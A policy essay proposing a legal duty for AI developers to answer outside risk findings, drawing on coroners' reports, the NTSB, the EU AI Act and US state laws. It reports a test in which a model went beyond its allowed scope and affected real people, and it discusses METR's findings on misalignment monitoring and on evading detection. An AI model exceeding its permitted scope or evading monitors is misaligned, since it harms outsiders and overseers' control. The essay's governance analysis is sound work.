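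Under Article 91, the Commission can then ask the developer for documents and information, which the developer must supply by a date the Commission sets. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying.

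These powers are far stronger than a response duty, but the Commission "may" use them and does not have to, so officials can read an alert and decide to do nothing. A developer that receives questions must answer them, but the questions may not match the panel's concerns. The Act also protects the confidentiality of what companies tell the Commission, so the public might never see the answers. The European Systemic Risk Board cannot fine anyone, but it is entitled to an explanation from the recipients of its recommendations.

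How much this matters depends on how actively the Commission supervises developers. Gardhouse and colleagues are doubtful, arguing that effective supervision needs deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. They also point out that several companies may share responsibility for one AI agent (a system that pursues goals with little human supervision). One company develops the model, another builds a product around it and a third uses the product. The developer might therefore truthfully reply to an alert about the model that the problem lies in the product.

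### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of the three main state laws on advanced AI that developers must already follow. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. When they release a new model, they must summarise their own risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to respond to the evaluators' conclusions.

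The law's whistleblower provisions contain one real response duty. A large developer must let employees who work on safety risks report a serious danger anonymously inside the company. It must then send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. Unlike the duty coroners rely on, this one continues after the first reply. The company must also share these reports and its responses with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. However, the replies are private, and an outside researcher who found the same danger would have no right to one.

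SB 53 could also make a voluntary promise binding. A large developer that does not follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote in its framework that it would answer evaluators' findings within 60 days, California could penalise it for failing to do so. The law does not require that promise, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against making it.

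The California law is also aimed at disasters much larger than one death. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A conversation like the one that worried the coroner in Winchester would therefore probably not count as a critical safety incident. Under the EU's definition, a single death can count as a serious incident.

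New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These are again duties to publish and report. The reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it runs from an incident, not from an outside warning.

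Illinois may come closer to requiring answers with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, so no developer has yet had to deal with an auditor's findings under the law. Audits give outsiders regular access to a company, which coroners and university researchers don't have. But if the company need not respond to each criticism, auditors could report the same problem every year without getting an answer.

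### Findings by outside evaluators

Some of the most detailed AI risk findings come from organisations with no power over developers. On 20 October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

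METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* also made three criticisms that call for an answer. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. And it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples the public version left out.

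No law obliged Anthropic to respond to any of these findings. A voluntary response could easily fail to address them, because the company could truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion without giving METR's reasons. The criticism of Anthropic's monitoring most needs a specific reply, since readers cannot see the examples behind it and have to rely on METR's account. Anthropic could say whether it accepts that criticism and what it has changed without publishing the examples.

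METR could make this criticism only because it had seen non-public material, and it will need the same cooperation for its next review. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to keep asking for an answer, whereas a coroner doesn't need the goodwill of the recipient of a PFD report.

No one has a duty to reply to the UK AI Security Institute's findings either, even though it is a government body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

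OpenAI and the institute seem to agree on the main point. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The public most needs to know whether OpenAI's safeguards are strong enough for models this capable, which a test with the safeguards switched off cannot show. The finding is more like a coroner's concern than an NTSB recommendation because it identifies a danger but leaves the remedy open. A useful reply would therefore have to explain what OpenAI is doing about the danger.

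If the NTSB had made the finding, it would have asked for that explanation by 1 March 2027, then published and graded it. There is no public database of such responses and grades for AI. Anyone checking whether Anthropic or OpenAI has answered an evaluator has to search company blogs, model documentation and press statements, and then judge for themselves whether the answer addresses the evaluator's finding.

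## How a response duty for AI risk findings could be designed

A legislature that wanted developers to answer AI risk findings could borrow most of the rules from existing systems. It would have to adapt those rules because AI developers replace their models within months, control most of the evidence about those models and sometimes have good reasons to keep a finding secret. The duty would also have to fit with proposed laws on testing and incidents.

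### Published proposals

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a rule that goes well beyond a duty to reply. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could then examine the system, work out the cause and recommend changes, which every relevant developer would have to implement.

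Ortega defends this by comparing the worst possible AI disasters with those in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens, where thousands of people could die within months. If a danger on that scale were imminent, an exchange of letters would be far too slow. But many AI risk findings are much less certain, and a compulsory remedy based on one investigation could impose a mistake on the whole industry. The same objection applies to letting coroners give orders. A response duty suits findings that are serious enough to need an answer but too uncertain to justify an order.

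Ortega uses aviation as a model, but his proposal has one agency both investigate and regulate, jobs that American aviation divides between the NTSB and the FAA. This separation helps when the regulator contributed to an accident, as the FAA did in the Reagan National collision. An AI regulator that had accepted a developer's safety case would likewise be a poor judge of whether the case had been sound. However, a separate investigator can only make recommendations, so it needs a response duty to make them harder to ignore.

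In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation, written mainly for the US government. It would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the report. The evaluator could ask the developer questions and receive "reasonable responses", but the developer would not have to respond to the review. The framework comes closer to a response duty in its section on penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a company's systems. Developers would have to tell the government what categories of weakness the tests had found and how far they had fixed them. Requiring developers to report the same information about an evaluator's findings would be a small step.

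Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. More outside testing would produce more findings, and the wait would give a developer time to answer them before the model helped build its successor.

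### Whose findings need an answer

Existing laws name who can issue a warning or recommendation that requires a response. A duty for AI needs a short list of issuers too, because anyone can publish a claim about a chatbot, and a company that had to answer thousands of them would probably send template replies. The list could include coroners, government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a public investigator of AI incidents if a country created one, and private evaluators whose work the law requires. Other researchers could ask one of these issuers to adopt a finding. The EU's scientific panel could play this role if its alerts went to developers as well as to the Commission.

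Private evaluators are the hardest to include because they depend on the developer for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions during the publication review. But an evaluator who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism before showing it to anyone.

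Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and set out conditions for independence, such as not owning shares in the company. The access should help METR find more, but Anthropic still grants it voluntarily.

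The best remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Anthropic's June framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and, particularly in high-stakes cases, assigning highly rated evaluators at random. A law could also give evaluators a right of access that continues after a critical finding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

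None of these measures guarantees candour. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a public body backed by statute, yet it complains that the Department of Energy restricts its access to information. Evaluators often don't know which documents a developer has, and neither independent funding nor a right of access fully solves that problem.

### How serious and specific a finding must be

A coroner in England and Wales can report almost any risk of further deaths, whereas California's AI law is aimed at catastrophes and would probably not cover the chatbot conversation that worried the coroner in Winchester. The coroners' threshold suits a response duty better, because writing a reply is a much smaller burden on a developer than withdrawing a model.

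A response duty for AI also needs a trigger that coroners do not have, covering flaws in the evidence a developer uses to show that its models are safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. A duty limited to dangerous models would not cover this finding, even though it raises doubts about whether Anthropic would recognise a dangerous model in time.

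The issuer should number its findings and identify the models and evidence that each one concerns. A May review by METR (2026) shows how specific findings can be. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. Anthropic could accept or reject each of these points in a sentence. If METR had criticised only a lack of analytical rigour, a company could have replied with long but general assurances.

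An AI evaluator should be free either to state a concern, as coroners do, or to recommend a specific action, as the NTSB does. It may know exactly how to improve a survey but have little idea how to repair a monitoring system it has only read about.

### Who signs the reply

The obvious person to sign an AI company's replies is the executive already responsible for its safety rules. The US Secretary of Transportation is personally responsible for answering the NTSB, and senior managers signed most of the Victorian replies to coroners, but Google's legal department answered the report about Leo Barber. Anthropic's June framework would make each developer name the corporate officer primarily accountable for implementing its safety framework, and that officer could also sign replies.

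A person can sign a reply without understanding the warning, as the department's handling of the Lakanal House coroner's letter showed. The officer should therefore have to confirm that they have read the original finding, and the board should receive both the finding and the reply. Many of the largest developers have already accepted a role for their boards in principle. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

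### How long the developer has

The 56 days allowed for replies to coroners and the 90 allowed for replies to the NTSB are both long for AI. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on misalignment 97 days after that date, on 20 October. A reply after another 90 days would arrive about six months after 15 July, and by then the company might truthfully say it had replaced the models.

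Anthropic has sometimes responded much faster without any legal duty. METR (2026) reviewed the company's 11 February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received a revised version on 3 March, 20 days after the date of the first. A more serious case began on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, in which the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

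Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed some of the changes the company had made and came out on 31 August, 27 days after the institute's report. The fuller analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out alongside an independent report on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report. This timing suggests a two-stage deadline, with 30 days to accept or dispute each finding and describe any immediate action, and 90 days for a full reply. However, one company's response to an embarrassing incident does not show what every developer could manage.

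The shorter stage would also fit Amodei's proposed wait. If a law imposed a 60-day wait and an evaluator published its findings by day 30, the developer's first reply would arrive just before the new model could start helping to build its successor. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would be too short for both the findings and the reply.

Even if responses are fast, a developer may replace a model before resolving a finding about it. The law should therefore attach the finding to the developer's safeguards or training methods where possible, so that releasing a new model does not close it. The developer would have to state whether the problem persists in every model it now uses, including those it has not released. A developer with evidence that the new model does not have the fault could ask for the equivalent of the NTSB's "No Longer Applicable" grade. This approach works well for a weak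 monitoring system but less well for a model's unexpected behaviour, because showing that a new model lacks the behaviour may require new tests, which could take longer than the model remains in use.

### What the reply must contain

American transport law is the best precedent because the Secretary must answer each recommendation separately, with a timetable or detailed reasons for refusing. An AI developer should have to state, for each finding:

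- whether it agrees with the facts, and if not, what evidence it has;
- what it will do and by when, or why it will do nothing;
- which models and uses the answer covers; and
- what it had already done, when, and for what reason.

The last item would separate action the finding prompted from action the developer had taken anyway. A developer could say it was still investigating, but only once and with a date for its decision.

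Lawyers would still have good reasons to keep the answers short. If a company admits in January that its monitoring missed dangerous behaviour, someone harmed in February may quote the admission in court. A law could bar claimants from using the reply as an admission of fault but let them prove the underlying facts in other ways. That would remove one reason for evasiveness, although it would also take useful evidence away from victims. Companies would still have reason to be evasive because regulators, investors and newspapers can read the reply too.

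Penalties for lying would not make replies more candid. Anthropic's June framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements in required disclosures, which would presumably include compulsory replies. A cautious lawyer would then write very little. Compulsory fields would limit how much the lawyer could leave out, but there is no convincing way to make a company volunteer an embarrassing fact that the evaluator has not found.

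### What the public can read

The default should be to publish both the finding and the reply, as the Chief Coroner and the NTSB do. AI findings need wider exceptions, because a detailed account of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, and a finding about how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help its competitors move faster. This may be a sound reason, since speeding up other developers could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more.

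METR's agreement with Anthropic gave METR the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A response duty could use the same approach, with a full reply for the issuer and a public version that marks each cut and gives the reason. The issuer should decide what to cut, as the Chief Coroner does for PFD reports, and the developer could appeal.

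If the developer can fix a weakness, the issuer could withhold the details until a set deadline for the fix. If a weakness has no fix, the public could learn only that a secret finding exists and what grade the reply received, and would have to trust the issuer. A legislative committee or second expert body could read the full documents, which would reduce the chance of a cover-up. But if the details really are dangerous, there is no good way to let bereaved families and outside researchers check the reply themselves.

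### Who grades the reply

The NTSB grades replies to its own recommendations, and the European Systemic Risk Board uses a team of assessors. Both arrangements have problems when the issuer is a private AI evaluator, which might be too harsh in order to defend its own finding, or too lenient because it wants access next time. A small public body should grade the reply instead, after publishing the evaluator's opinion of it. That body would need engineers who could read the unredacted reply and question the developer.

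The grader would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposal for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's capacity. A response duty depends less on capacity, since the developer must reply even if the grader is short of staff. But ungraded replies would pile up, and developers would soon notice that nobody was reading them.

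European aviation law gives investigators 60 days to assess a reply to a safety recommendation. A body that grades replies to AI risk findings should aim for 30 days. It should grade the reply first, then grade the promised action when it falls due. It should publish the two grades separately so that readers don't take a good reply as evidence that the model is safer.

### What follows silence or a poor answer

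Publishing a list of non-responders costs almost nothing and may be enough to get replies from companies that care about their reputation. It would not have been enough for Tesla, which left the NTSB's recommendations unanswered for four years despite plenty of publicity. Anthropic's June framework would let the government seek penalties from developers that fail to carry out evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. Legislators could apply the same penalties to developers that fail to reply.

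A poor reply should be handled differently, because fining a developer for an unconvincing argument would come close to ordering it to agree. American nuclear safety law offers a better approach. The grader could explain what was wrong and require the developer to give a second, reasoned answer within 30 days. If the second answer was also inadequate, the grader would send the file to a regulator with power over the AI model. The developer could still refuse to act without breaking the response duty, but the regulator would have both sides of the argument when deciding whether to intervene.

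A response duty is harder to apply to developers outside the issuer's country. The report about Leo Barber went to Google UK, which replied that an American company typically provided the services. A law could bind any developer that offers its model to people in the country and require it to appoint a local representative with authority to answer. This should work for companies that have customers or staff there to lose.

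For other developers, the government might have to go through the cloud companies that run their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways of governing AI while people are using it. It found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Cloud companies also have no control over models that people can download and run on their own computers. Even where a cloud company could cut off a developer, doing so over an unanswered letter would punish every user of the model.

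Foreign developers might also refuse to answer because a useful reply would reveal too much. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies requires a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A response duty cannot create that trust, so when a foreign developer will not answer, the best an issuer can do is publish the finding and address it to local companies that host or use the model, since they may at least be able to stop doing so.

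### A hypothetical example

This example is hypothetical. No law requires Anthropic to answer METR, and the recommendations, reply and grades are invented. It starts from a real METR finding that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the monitoring, covering automated checks on what models have done, measures that block some actions in advance, and the limitations of both.

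Suppose that METR had the powers of a coroner on 20 October 2026. It would send Anthropic a concern that the monitoring might miss dangerous actions by models that staff use inside the company, and that readers of the public report would think the monitoring stronger than it is. It could not suggest a remedy. With the NTSB's powers, it could make two recommendations:

- **M-1:** Have an outside evaluator measure how often the monitoring misses harmful actions, and fix the weaknesses that this reveals.
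- **M-2:** Publish the examples left out of the public risk report.

Anthropic might answer the recommendations as follows, in a letter signed by the officer responsible for its safety framework.

- **On M-1:** Accepted. An outside evaluator will start testing on 1 February 2027. Anthropic will publish the share of harmful actions missed by 30 April and fix the most serious weaknesses by 30 June. The tests will cover every model in internal use, including those introduced since July.
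- **On M-2:** Refused in part. The examples would show people how to avoid detection. By 28 February Anthropic will instead publish the number of examples, the type of failure in each and a statement from METR on whether this summary is fair.
- **Action already taken:** A dated list of changes to the monitoring since July, with the reason for each.

| | Coroner-style duty | NTSB-style duty |
|---|---|---|
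| Reply due | 15 December 2026 (56 days) | 18 January 2027 (90 days) |
| Grade for the reply above | None | M-1: "Open, Acceptable Response"; M-2: "Open, Acceptable Alternate Response" |
| Grade for an evasive reply | None | "Open, Unacceptable Response" |
| Next step | None by the issuer | The issuer checks progress and can ask Anthropic to reconsider |

The grade for M-2 depends on whether the summary would give readers an accurate picture of the monitoring. If so, Anthropic would have met the recommendation's purpose in another way. If METR refused to call the summary fair, the grade should change to unacceptable.

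An evasive reply might correctly point out that METR agreed the overall risk was low, and add that Anthropic is continually improving its monitoring. This reply would lack the timetable required by the coroner-style duty, but the issuer could not send it back. It would appear online, and Anthropic would stay off the list of non-responders. Under the NTSB-style duty, the issuer would reply that METR had attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, so its agreement did not show that the monitoring was adequate.

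Even the good reply would leave both recommendations open. An AI issuer could close M-1 as "Acceptable Action" only after Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses. Publishing the test results in April would fulfil only half of Anthropic's promise. The NTSB normally expects an update once a year, which could mean January 2028, when Anthropic might be using quite different models and monitoring. The issuer should instead ask for evidence on 30 June 2027, the date Anthropic had chosen.
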